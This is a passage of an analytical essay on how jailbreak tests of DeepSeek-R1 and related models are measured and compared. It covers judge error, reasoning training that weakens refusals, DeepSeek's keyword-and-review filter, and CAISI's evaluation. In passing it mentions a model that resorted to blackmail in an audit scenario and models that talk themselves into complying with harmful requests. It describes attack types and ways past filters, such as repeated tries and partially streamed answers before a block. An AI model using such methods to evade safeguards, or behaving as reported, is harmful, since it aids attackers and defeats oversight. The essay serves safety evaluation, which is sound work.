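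Judge errors also build up over repeated tries, just as an attacker's chances do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and the program stops at the first flagged answer, 240 tries will produce a false success 91% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues saw this with an attack that tries many variations. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before they corrected for the judge's mistakes and the lowest afterwards. People verified the jailbreaks in Cisco's R1 test, which gave it some protection, but Cisco did not say what standard they applied.

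A simple correction is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. Gao recommends this, as do Schwinn and colleagues, but a tester can't safely reuse a precision figure from another study, because precision depends on what share of the answers are harmful. If every answer is harmful, no flag can be wrong, and multiplying a true rate of 100% by HarmBench's 0.835 would wrongly lower it to 83.5%. The tester has to measure precision by checking a sample of answers from each model and attack.

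Checking a judge separately on each model matters because the judge can make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful answers exactly half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. It flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones from the first model, compared with 90% and 30% from the second. The reported attack success rates are therefore 46% and 60%, although the models are equally safe. Similarly, in practice, judges have often mistaken one Claude model's way of handling harmful requests for compliance.

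This problem may well affect R1, because its chain of thought makes its responses unlike those of most models it was compared with. R1's HarmBench score improved when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought. Some of that improvement may have come from removing harmful text, and some from removing text that only discussed the request but that the judge marked as harmful.

An attack success rate also depends on how much of the answer the judge reads. Mazeika and colleagues found that cutting off answers at different lengths changed success rates by up to 30% under the keyword-matching judges of earlier studies. For HarmBench, they set a standard length of 512 tokens (word fragments). R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics problems. If its reasoning about a harmful request is even a tenth as long, a tester who keeps the 512-token limit will be judging the chain of thought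 and may never see the answer.

Judges don't account for all of R1's poor results. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers checked answers by hand and found R1's easier to classify because most were clearly unsafe. Many also contained more detail than the question called for.

### Compliance and usefulness

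A judge can also correctly label an answer as compliant even though it is of no use to a criminal. HarmBench focuses on willingness to comply, which makes sense for measuring refusals but doesn't show how much help an attacker got.

For most dangerous requests, testers can't check whether the answer would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They then jailbroke the models and checked their answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A complicated jailbreak can apparently get a model to answer but make the answer much worse.

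This drawback for attackers has shrunk as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models and measured the models' accuracy on five sets of biology and other science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when set to reason as long as possible. One advanced automated jailbreak reduced its performance by only 2%.

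Losses were larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and they averaged 40% in an early experiment where the model worked as an agent on a longer task. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Neither team tested R1, so these figures don't show how much worse its jailbroken answers were than its normal ones.

Scoring the quality of each answer partly solves this problem. Murphy and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, used StrongREJECT, a test whose judge records whether the model refused and then rates how specific and convincing any answer is. A vague answer that would count as a full success under a yes-or-no rule gets a low score. CAISI also scored how detailed the answers were when it tested GLM-5.2, a later Chinese open-weight model.

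Quality scores can also be wrong. Murphy and colleagues describe a case in which an automated jailbreak turned a request about deceiving a doctor to get amphetamines into a vague question about someone under stress. The answer could do little harm, but StrongREJECT's judge scored it as highly harmful. They also retrained one of DeepSeek's distilled models to stop refusing, and it scored over 93% for harmfulness. When they read its output, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse, which a judge can miss if it rates how convincing an answer sounds without checking whether it is correct.

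### What a report needs to state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define exactly what they are measuring, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and type of attack. In practice, readers can compare two models' rates only if the report gives the following for both:

- the exact version of the model, its settings, where it ran and which filters were on
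- the requests, or at least how the tester chose them and how many there were of each kind
- the type of attack, the maximum number of tries per request, and whether the rate counts requests or individual tries
- the judge, its definition of a harmful answer, how much of the response it read, and how often it agreed with people
- the number of successes and the total they came from, so that readers can work out a confidence interval

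Outsiders can rarely fill gaps in a report later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because earlier researchers' records were not detailed enough to reanalyse.

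## Did reasoning training make R1 less safe than DeepSeek's earlier model?

Cisco suggested that reinforcement learning and other cheap training methods may have weakened R1's safety, but it had no results for DeepSeek-V3, the general model that DeepSeek released a month before R1. Academic groups have since given both models the same harmful requests. Their results conflict for direct requests, but under jailbreaks R1 was mostly about as safe as V3 or slightly safer.

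Even a clear gap would be hard to interpret, because R1 was trained from the same base model as V3, not from V3 itself. That base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had learned to predict text but not to refuse requests. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages of R1's training. DeepSeek first taught a copy of V3-Base to reason and used it to produce about 600,000 worked examples. The company then trained the original V3-Base on those examples and 200,000 others that involved no reasoning. The final round of training included safety training.

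R1 therefore never had V3's refusals, so its training could not have removed them, and no later stage of training could have undone R1's own refusals. Comparing R1 with V3 means comparing two courses of training that may differ in how much safety work they included, as well as in reasoning.

### Direct requests

Three other groups published comparisons in early 2025. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng et al., 2025) came mainly from Beihang University in Beijing. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) came from two University of California campuses and Cisco's research arm, and *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei et al., 2025) came from the telecoms company China Unicom. In this table, the failure rate is the share of answers that the judge counted as harmful, except for Zhang and colleagues,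 where it is the share of risky questions that the model did not refuse.

| Study | Requests | Judge | R1 failure rate | V3 failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marjanović and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench, in English | Llama Guard | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| Ying and colleagues | Four of the five categories in a set of 3,100, in English | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, with human checks on a sample | 62.2% | 12.9% |
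| Ying and colleagues | The same categories in Chinese | The same | 22.5% | 9.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,694 from AIR-Bench, in English | GPT-4o | 48.4% | 61.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 463 open questions, in Chinese | Not named | 32.4% | 40.2% |

In Marjanović and colleagues' test, R1 failed 60 of 200 requests and V3 failed 36. Half of that difference comes from requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where the percentages imply that R1 failed 13 of 28 and V3 failed one. On the other 172 requests, R1 failed 27% and V3 failed 20%. The 13 failures are a serious concern for anyone worried about chemical weapons, but a test set with fewer such requests would have shown a much smaller gap between the models.

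Ying and colleagues based their requests on a Chinese government standard for generative AI. The four categories cover violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of people's rights. R1 failed more often than V3 in every category and in both languages. The gap was widest for commercial misconduct in English, with failure rates of 69.0% for R1 and 11.2% for V3, so political questions don't explain it.

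Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found R1 safer than V3 on AIR-Bench, a test set drawn from government regulations and company policies. But R1 did worse than V3 on cybersecurity. It gave safe responses to 7.4% of 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 14.6% for V3, and to 49.6% of 500 tasks that involved running code, compared with 82.2% for V3.

Zhang and colleagues also got a mixed result. R1 refused more of the risky open questions than V3, but it correctly answered 71.4% of 1,567 multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, compared with 84.2% for V3. Some of those errors may not be safety failures. For example, when asked about a disputed reef in the South China Sea, R1 stated China's claim to sovereignty instead of choosing an option. The researchers called this response safe, but it doesn't count as a correct choice.

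The results depend heavily on how each study defines failure. Zhang and colleagues judged none of R1's answers to the open questions harmful, and only two of V3's. About a third of R1's answers were neither refusals nor judged harmful. Ying and colleagues, who followed the same government standard, counted 22.5% of R1's Chinese answers as unsafe.

### English and Chinese

In the test by Ying and colleagues, R1's failure rate was 40 percentage points higher in English than in Chinese, while V3's was less than 4 points higher. The average language gap they report for the two models, 21.7 points, comes almost entirely from R1.

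When Marjanović and colleagues asked R1 about cultural values, it usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning before answering in English, but often wrote none in Chinese. If R1 also skips its reasoning when it receives a harmful request in Chinese, it would be working much like an ordinary chat model, and its failure rate might be closer to V3's for that reason. Neither team tested this. Whatever the cause, R1's results in English are a poor guide to how it responds in Chinese.

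### Jailbreaks

R1 did worse than V3 on direct requests, but jailbreaks mostly narrowed or reversed that gap. Marjanović and colleagues had R1 write jailbreaks, which succeeded 72.5% of the time on R1 and 66.0% on V3. The same jailbreaks succeeded 73.0% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model that had complied with only 0.5% of direct requests. In Ying and colleagues' test, where people checked every answer, V3 failed 95% to 100% of the time in most categories, while R1 typically failed 80% to 90% of the time in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. Zhou and colleagues used 810 jailbreak prompts, and R1 failed 73.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for V3.

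R1's reasoning may have helped it here. Zhou and colleagues found cases in which the chain of thought identified the danger and R1 then gave a fairly safe answer. They also found cases in which the chain of thought identified the danger but R1 answered anyway, or in which R1 treated the jailbreak's cover story as true.

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three pairs of models with and without reasoning, using 35 sets of attack prompts, or probes. The reasoning models had an average attack success rate of 42.5% and the others 45.5%. For the DeepSeek pair, R1's average was 34.9% and V3's was 39.1%, but the averages conceal enormous differences between types of attack:

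| Type of attack | Number of probes | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 26.2% | 26.0% |
| Attempts to override instructions | 6 | 52.6% | 52.0% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 64.2% | 89.5% |
| Malicious web code | 4 | 0.0% | 37.2% |
| Hidden control codes | 2 | 55.2% | 59.2% |
| Automated rewording | 1 | 81.5% | 3.7% |
| Added text suffix | 1 | 47.4% | 0.0% |

R1 has the better overall result because the two types of attack on which it did far worse account for only two of the 35 probes. If each type of attack counts equally, R1's average rises to about 47% and V3's falls to about 38%. The reasoning models' 3-point advantage across all three pairs also disappears. No weighting is obviously correct, so the study is weak evidence that reasoning makes models more robust.

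The automated rewording result best supports Cisco's suspicion. Cisco's team had published that attack the year before and used a more capable successor on R1. If V3 resists this whole family of attacks, Cisco's program might have done much worse against V3 than against R1. However, the percentages are consistent with only 27 answers per model, with 22 successes against R1 and one against V3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also failed 81.5% of the time, twice as often as the Alibaba model without reasoning. In the third pair, a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Llama failed 25.9% of the time and Meta's own Llama model 48.1%. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always make a model more vulnerable to this attack.

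### Possible reasons for R1's failures

Marjanović and colleagues point out that R1 has had little safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suspect the same. This fits DeepSeek's report that it used the harmlessness score only in the final 400 steps of training. It also fits the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which responded safely to 70.1% of the AIR-Bench prompts and 80.9% of the requests for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's filters may have contributed to those figures, but a product built on a reasoning model can refuse far more often than R1 does.

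Ying and colleagues instead blame R1's visible chain of thought. They didn't compare R1's results with the reasoning shown and hidden, so their test can't rule out other explanations. Zhou and colleagues judged the reasoning and the final answers separately. R1's reasoning was safe for 48.5% of AIR-Bench prompts and its answers for 51.6%. On the tasks that involved running code, the figures were 38.9% and 49.6%. In one example, R1 refused a request after noting that breaking into a computer network was illegal, but the user could still read the methods it had already discussed in its reasoning.

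Harmful reasoning is a problem for anyone who deploys R1 with its chain of thought visible, but its effect in these two tests was only 3 to 11 points. An effect of that size would leave most of the 49-point gap in English in Ying and colleagues' test unexplained.

Reasoning ability also affects how much harm a failure can do. When R1 and V3 both gave unsafe answers to an AIR-Bench prompt, two automated scorers tended to rate R1's as more helpful. In simulated phishing conversations, R1 scored 2.89 out of 5 for skill at manipulating the victim, compared with 2.17 for V3. R1 could therefore be more dangerous than V3 even on requests that both accept.

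The evidence on R1 supports a narrower claim than Cisco's. R1 complied with many harmful requests, and when it did, its answers were more helpful than V3's, but it wasn't consistently more willing to comply than V3. None of these groups trained V3-Base on the same safety data without the reasoning training, so the effect of reasoning training on R1's refusals remains unknown.

### Models that had refusals to lose

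R1's distilled models are a better test of whether reasoning training makes models less likely to refuse, because some of them started from models that other companies had already trained to refuse. The 70-billion-parameter version began as Llama 3.3 70B. Zhou and colleagues found that the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% for the original Llama model to 46.0% for the distilled version on AIR-Bench, and from 70.4% to 43.2% in tests about running code. They describe the loss of safety as consistent, but jailbreak attacks succeeded less often against the distilled version (74.6%, down from 82.1%).

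In *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used HarmBench and its own judge to test five smaller distilled models and four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They did not test R1 itself. Direct requests succeeded 34% to 42% of the time on the distilled models and 9.7% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo. The gap was wider for hand-written jailbreaks, which succeeded 31% to 42% of the time on the distilled models and 2.6% on GPT-4 Turbo. But one automated attack succeeded more often on GPT-4 Turbo, at 57.7%, than on the distilled models, at 37% to 53%.

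Wu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models become more vulnerable to attack as they get larger. An attack that uses the model's weights succeeded 33% of the time on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) and 55% on the largest (32 billion). But the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model was only 36%, and direct requests worked about equally often on every model from 7 billion parameters up. Size isn't the only difference between the models, since DeepSeek built the 8-billion-parameter one on Llama and others on Alibaba's Qwen. Wu and colleagues didn't test the original Llama and Qwen models, so their figures don't show what distillation changed.

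*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) did compare models before and after training, using Qwen2.5 models and 1,418 harmful prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, as R1's distilled models did, raised the share of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it by about 3 points, although Cisco had suspected reinforcement learning of helping to make R1 less safe.

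Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the difference. Their form of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For a given prompt, let g be the chance that a line of reasoning ends in a correct answer, s the chance that it ends in a safe one, and β the strength of the penalty. Ideal training multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning by w = exp(g/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. The safety rate then changes by:

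change in safety rate = Cov(s, w) ÷ E[w]

Here Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both taken over the lines of reasoning that the starting model would produce. If correctness is unrelated to safety, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. The argument's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. In practice, training on mathematics changes weights that the model also uses when it receives a harmful request.

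The average fall of 3 points is also less reassuring because some of the starting models rarely refused harmful requests. One mathematics model had given harmful answers to 62.6% of the prompts in the largest test set, and its rate fell after training. Among models that had already learned to follow instructions, the rates on that set rose, from 14.3% to 17.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 9.9% to 15.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's rate much more, to 50.3% in one case.

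*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports much larger safety losses. After training on harmless mathematics or code, models that had complied with less than 5% of 313 harmful requests complied with 60% to 95% of them. The affected models included two types trained with reinforcement learning alone, which conflicts with the result from Cho and colleagues. The two teams tested different models and scored them differently. Yong and Bach used a five-point scale, where 1 means completely safe, with a threshold of 2, so they may have counted mild answers as unsafe that a yes-or-no judge would pass.

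Yong and Bach's explanation is that the models reason their way into complying with harmful requests. A model might assume, with no evidence, that someone asking how to steal card details is a security professional testing a shop's defences. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the successful attacks. The models could still recognise harmful requests, and labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe when asked. When Yong and Bach strengthened one model's internal signal that a request was harmful, it began refusing again.

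Reasoning training can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, and the evidence is strongest for training on worked examples. Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning alone weakens them.

### Restoring the refusals

A few training examples can repair the damage. Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of safety reasoning to one model's training, and it refused over 95% of harmful requests without getting worse at reasoning. This suggests that reasoning ability doesn't have to come with weak refusals.

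Other repairs have harmed reasoning more. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which surveys the methods, notes that training on short, stock refusals restores refusals but can badly damage reasoning. Researchers have also tried training on longer safety explanations from a stronger model, and on refusals written by the model being repaired. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares supervised repair with reinforcement learning. On a test of difficult science questions, one supervised method lowered a model's score from 49.2 to 47.5, while reinforcement learning left it at 49.7 and gave better safety results.

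A repaired model may still miss a harmful aim that the user doesn't state openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two repaired versions of R1's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Both responded safely every time a long text stated the harmful aim outright, but less reliably when they had to infer it from scattered fragments.

The repairs may also be fragile. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse, using three methods. They wanted refusals that didn't depend on a few easily damaged components, caused no loss of general ability, and could be corrected with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three.

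## How much do the filters around a model change the result?

When DeepSeek combined its test questions with jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time without the company's filter and 4.3% of the time with it.

Those figures come from a safety report in the later, peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1*. *Nature* published that version on 17 September 2025, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, almost eight months after DeepSeek released the model. DeepSeek copied four sets of benchmark scores in the report from a Stanford leaderboard in April 2025, so at least some of the results date from after the release. The report is therefore poor evidence of what the company knew about R1's safety when it released the weights.

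### How DeepSeek's filter works

After each exchange, DeepSeek's filter compares the user's message with a list of keywords linked to safety and ethics. If there is a match, the filter sends the message and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3 with instructions to check them against 11 standards. DeepSeek uses the result to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

The standards cover areas including crime, self-harm, discrimination, privacy, and risky financial or medical advice. Under the first standard, V3 should watch for jailbreaks and not excuse a harmful answer because it has a disclaimer. Another requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations", so the same filter could enforce political rules.

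The keyword step saves money because V3 reviews only the conversations that match a keyword, but V3 never reviews a harmful exchange that matches none. DeepSeek did not report how many of the filter's misses happened this way and how many happened because V3 approved a harmful answer.

A filter that runs after the model has answered may also act too late. When Ablove and colleagues tested DeepSeek's chat site with political questions, 62% of the blocks came while the model was answering. By then the user's browser had received almost a full-length answer on average, which the user could sometimes see briefly before an error message replaced it.

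Blocks at this stage were also inconsistent. Across the five Chinese services in the study, filters cut off answers to 349 questions at least once (counting each service separately), but only 29 of them in all five runs. DeepSeek's site always blocked certain other questions before the model had produced anything. A review that runs after each exchange couldn't have caused those early blocks, so the site probably had at least one more filter than the paper describes.

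### Results with and without the filter

DeepSeek tested R1 and V3 with and without filters on HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, and on its own set of 1,120 questions, which it asked with and without jailbreaks. For its own questions, it counted refusals separately from safe and unsafe answers.

| Model | Unsafe, plain questions | Refused, plain questions | Unsafe, jailbreaks | Refused, jailbreaks | HarmBench score |
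|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% | 35.0 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% | 89.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% | 67.0 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% | 83.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% | 83.3 |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% | 84.0 |
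| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% | 72.7 |

R1 did worse than every other model on all three tests without the filter, but better than all three closed models with it, although its lead over o1 on the plain questions was only about six answers. The closed models also had their companies' filters on, so it is fairer to use the filtered R1 when comparing complete services.

The filter also made R1 refuse much more often. On the plain questions, unsafe answers fell by 16.7 percentage points, but refusals rose by 21.7 points. If R1's own answers were the same in both runs, the filter withdrew about 187 unsafe answers and 56 safe ones. All 1,120 questions were about sensitive subjects, so these figures don't show how often the filter interrupts an ordinary conversation.

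Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 10.7% of the plain questions and refused only 3.6%. Most of its safe responses were therefore answers that dealt with the risk, which a filter can't produce because it can only remove what the model wrote. DeepSeek's filter brought R1's rate of unsafe answers down to about Claude's level, but with many more refusals.

The filter removed two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers to plain questions and 95% of those to jailbreaks. As a result, the filtered R1 gave unsafe answers half as often to jailbreaks as to plain questions, the reverse of what one would expect from an attack. The filter may have worked better on jailbreaks because their templates tend to be long, which gives the keyword list more to match, and because V3 had instructions to look for such templates. The answers to jailbreaks may also have been more blatantly harmful. DeepSeek did not test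 these explanations.

The filter worked best on questions about crime, where it cut unsafe answers from 28.9% to 6.6%. For questions about discrimination, the rate fell only from 19.7% to 9.1%. This may be because requests for help with a crime contain more telltale words. Without the filter, R1's rate on crime questions was the highest of any model in the comparison, so DeepSeek's claim that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on illegal behaviour is true only with the filter on.

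DeepSeek also translated the questions into 50 languages and gave each model a score out of 100. A safe answer earned five points, a refusal four and an unsafe answer none. R1 scored 74.2 without the filter and 85.9 with it, compared with 88.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 75.2 for GPT-4o. Applying the same scoring to R1's Chinese and English results gives 73.7 without the filter and 86.0 with it, so the filter seems to have helped about as much, on average, across the 50 languages.

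### What DeepSeek's figures can support

DeepSeek wrote the questions, collected the jailbreaks, built the filter and ran the tests, so the results aren't independent, even though the paper was peer reviewed. Outsiders can't fully rebuild the filter, because the paper includes the instructions for V3 but not the keyword list. The unfiltered figures are easier to believe, because a company has little reason to exaggerate how badly its own model does, and anyone with enough computing power can test the weights.

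A company that writes both a filter and the questions for testing it may, even by accident, choose keywords that suit those questions. The HarmBench result is some reassurance, because other researchers wrote those requests and the filter still cut R1's unsafe answers from 65% to 10.7%.

R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5 on the other five public benchmarks in the report, close to most of its rivals. DeepSeek reported only one score for each benchmark, so HarmBench is the only public benchmark on which it showed the filter's effect.

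KELA's successful jailbreaks of DeepSeek's live chat service in January 2025 don't necessarily conflict with the 4.3% of attacks that got through in DeepSeek's own tests. A determined tester will still find some attacks that get past such a filter, and DeepSeek may have improved it between January and those tests.

None of DeepSeek's jailbreaks adapted to the filter. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a commentary on a Springer Nature community site, calls the safety evaluation very thorough but says it is "all static testing", which can't detect the attacks that malicious users will invent. An attacker could also keep trying. If each try had an independent 4.3% chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of getting an answer within 16 tries.

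A company that hosts a model can notice a user who repeatedly tries to get past its safeguards. OpenAI, for example, emails a warning to customers whose requests repeatedly reach its high risk levels. DeepSeek's current manual lets a business attach an identifier to each of its users, partly to help with safety reviews. DeepSeek's jailbreak test and most outside tests don't measure how much protection such monitoring adds.

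DeepSeek's unfiltered results also conflict with the academic comparisons of R1 and V3. Zhou and colleagues found R1 somewhat safer than V3 under jailbreaks, as did Ying and colleagues, but in DeepSeek's test R1 failed 85.9% of the time and V3 only 36.4%. The groups used different jailbreaks, which may be enough to explain the conflict. The judge may also have read R1's chain of thought, which lowered R1's score on HarmBench, but DeepSeek did not say whether it did so in the jailbreak test.

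DeepSeek concludes that R1's "inherent safety level" is moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. Its figures for plain questions and for the 50 languages support that, but R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o under jailbreaks and scored 38 points lower on HarmBench.

The company also attributes open-weight models' worse results under jailbreaks to the lack of a filter when people run them locally. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported more generally that open-source systems are particularly vulnerable to attack. The table fits that conclusion poorly, because Qwen2.5 72B, which is also Chinese and open-weight, gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o to plain questions (13.8% against 22.0%) and about as many under jailbreaks.

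DeepSeek did not specify whether it ran Qwen2.5 from the weights or through Alibaba's service, which may have had its own filters. V3 is a more reliable comparison, because DeepSeek certainly tested it without a filter. Under jailbreaks, V3 was only 6 points worse than GPT-4o with OpenAI's filters on. R1's 85.9% is far higher than V3's or Qwen2.5's rate, so the missing filter can't fully explain it.

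### The same model on different hosts

To check DeepSeek's results, an outside tester would send the same requests to the same weights on DeepSeek's own service and on a host without filters, keeping all other settings the same. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) attempted a similar comparison with an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using Moonshot's service and the official weights on Together, an American hosting company.

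K3's results on Moonshot's service and on Together were very different. In one scenario, it resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and in 22% to 26% on Together. But reasoning was on for the Moonshot runs and off for the Together runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the filter from that of reasoning.

K3 refused or returned nothing for 70% of harmless prompts on Moonshot's service, compared with 4% on Together. Agarwal attributes this to Moonshot's filter, because most of the responses were empty. He may be right, but a reasoning model can also return an empty answer if it reaches its output limit before it finishes reasoning, and the audit left such settings at each host's default. The audit's appendix also lists different figures for the same test. The audit is good evidence that K3's behaviour depends on how people access it, but it doesn't measure how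 much the filter contributed.

*The name is not the model* (2026) describes an experiment that kept more of the settings the same. The researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview through Google's API and, at the same time, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. Both routes used identical instructions telling the model to be as helpful as possible. A panel of 11 models judged 57% of the answers from the OpenRouter route harmful, compared with 12% from Google's.

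The experiment doesn't show that a filter caused the gap, because Gemini is a closed model and no outsider can confirm that both routes led to the same weights. Turning off Google's documented content filters made almost no difference. The model complied with 3 of 100 requests with them off and 4 of 80 with them on. The researcher suspects hidden instructions or some other policy layer.

Through OpenRouter, the measured compliance rate then fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days, although the model's version label stayed the same. Some of that fall could be chance, since each later figure comes from a single run. Still, a test of a hosted model may soon be out of date, whereas R1's January 2025 weights do not change.

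Running an open-weight model through an independent host doesn't guarantee an unfiltered test. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, through a free host on OpenRouter, to classify harmful prompts rather than answer them. The host rejected 123 of the prompts with an error code. Harmless messages sent in the same period went through, so the paper concluded that the host had a filter in front of the model. A tester who counted those errors as refusals would have overstated how often the model itself refused.

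The effects of filters are harder to separate from a model's trained behaviour when the model is closed. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models refused biology research prompts far more often than any other company's, and attributes the refusals to Anthropic's service rather than to the weights. Nearly all the refusals fell under a single reason code, which suggests a few standard refusals instead of case-by-case reasoning. This is weak evidence, because training can also produce stock refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between a closed model's trained behaviour and its filters as "empirically opaque".

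### Choosing the right comparison

The results with the filter on are the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to use DeepSeek's app. Ordinary users aren't trying to jailbreak the model, so the most relevant figures are those for plain questions, where 8.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 9.0% to 22.0% for the three closed models. Users can also expect refusals on sensitive subjects about a quarter of the time. Because the app shows R1's chain of thought, the filtered HarmBench score that applies is 89.3, not the 96.3 R1 scored with its reasoning hidden.

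A company that builds a product on the downloaded weights gets the unfiltered model. Some of its customers may try jailbreaks, so both the 25.2% and the 85.9% matter, and it is reasonable to compare them with the figures for closed services that include filters. DeepSeek recommends that such companies add a similar filter and adapt the standards to their needs. They would have to write their own keyword list and pay for a second model to review conversations. They also couldn't assume that DeepSeek's 4.3% applied to their own system without testing it.

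Filtering varies between developers' programming interfaces, so companies that use one need to check what it includes. According to Qwen Cloud's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities*, Alibaba's service for developers passes every request through automatic moderation. DeepSeek's interface now applies its stricter checks only when the customer asks for them, and it counts the text generated by that review toward the customer's token total.

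The filter on DeepSeek's service matters much less for someone seeking harmful help, because that person can use a copy of R1 without it. The relevant comparison is between unfiltered R1 under jailbreaks and the closed services with all their safeguards on. Even R1's 85.9% may understate the risk, since further training can weaken its remaining refusals. The full model needs expensive hardware, which will deter some people unless they can rent access from a host that runs the model without a filter.

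## What did the US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek find, and is the criticism of it fair?

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, made much the same comparison between bare Chinese models and complete American services in an evaluation published on 30 September 2025. It tested R1, a May 2025 update called R1-0528, and V3.1, the successor to DeepSeek-V3. It compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the evaluation.

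According to NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, most of the 19 benchmarks measured ability, and the best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost all of them. CAISI also tested jailbreaks, agent hijacking and the models' tendency to repeat Chinese government narratives. Critics called the whole evaluation political, but their objections are more convincing against the press release than against the measurements.

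### The jailbreak test

R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Those models included the open-weight gpt-oss as well as closed models. The requests covered harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. NIST described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the other two DeepSeek models tested did no better.

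*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives slightly different figures, 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. R1-0528's 94% is just below DeepSeek's range. Ticong's examples are phishing and malware, so the article's figures may cover only some of the requests.

NIST's release gives neither the number of requests nor the rule for scoring answers. The gap is so wide that the missing sample size matters little. Even if CAISI had used only 50 requests, the rates would correspond to 47 and 4 requests answered, with 95% intervals of about 83% to 99% and 2% to 19%.

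Scoring errors probably can't explain the gap either. If R1-0528 had given harmful answers to only half the requests, and the judge had caught all of those, the judge would also have had to flag 88% of the harmless answers to reach 94%, while flagging almost none of the American models' refusals. A more likely problem is that the judge counted vague or useless answers as compliance. NIST's 2025 release gives only the percentage, but when CAISI tested a later Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained.

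The 94% also fits with DeepSeek's own result of 85.9% for the original R1 without its filter, although the requests and jailbreaks were different.

The 8% is harder to interpret, because a model that resists a well-known jailbreak may still fail against a new one. CAISI made this point in an earlier post on agent hijacking, where it advised testers to use attacks optimised for each system. The result still shows that someone who copied a familiar jailbreak from the internet would have much more success with R1-0528 than with GPT-5.

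### The hijacking test

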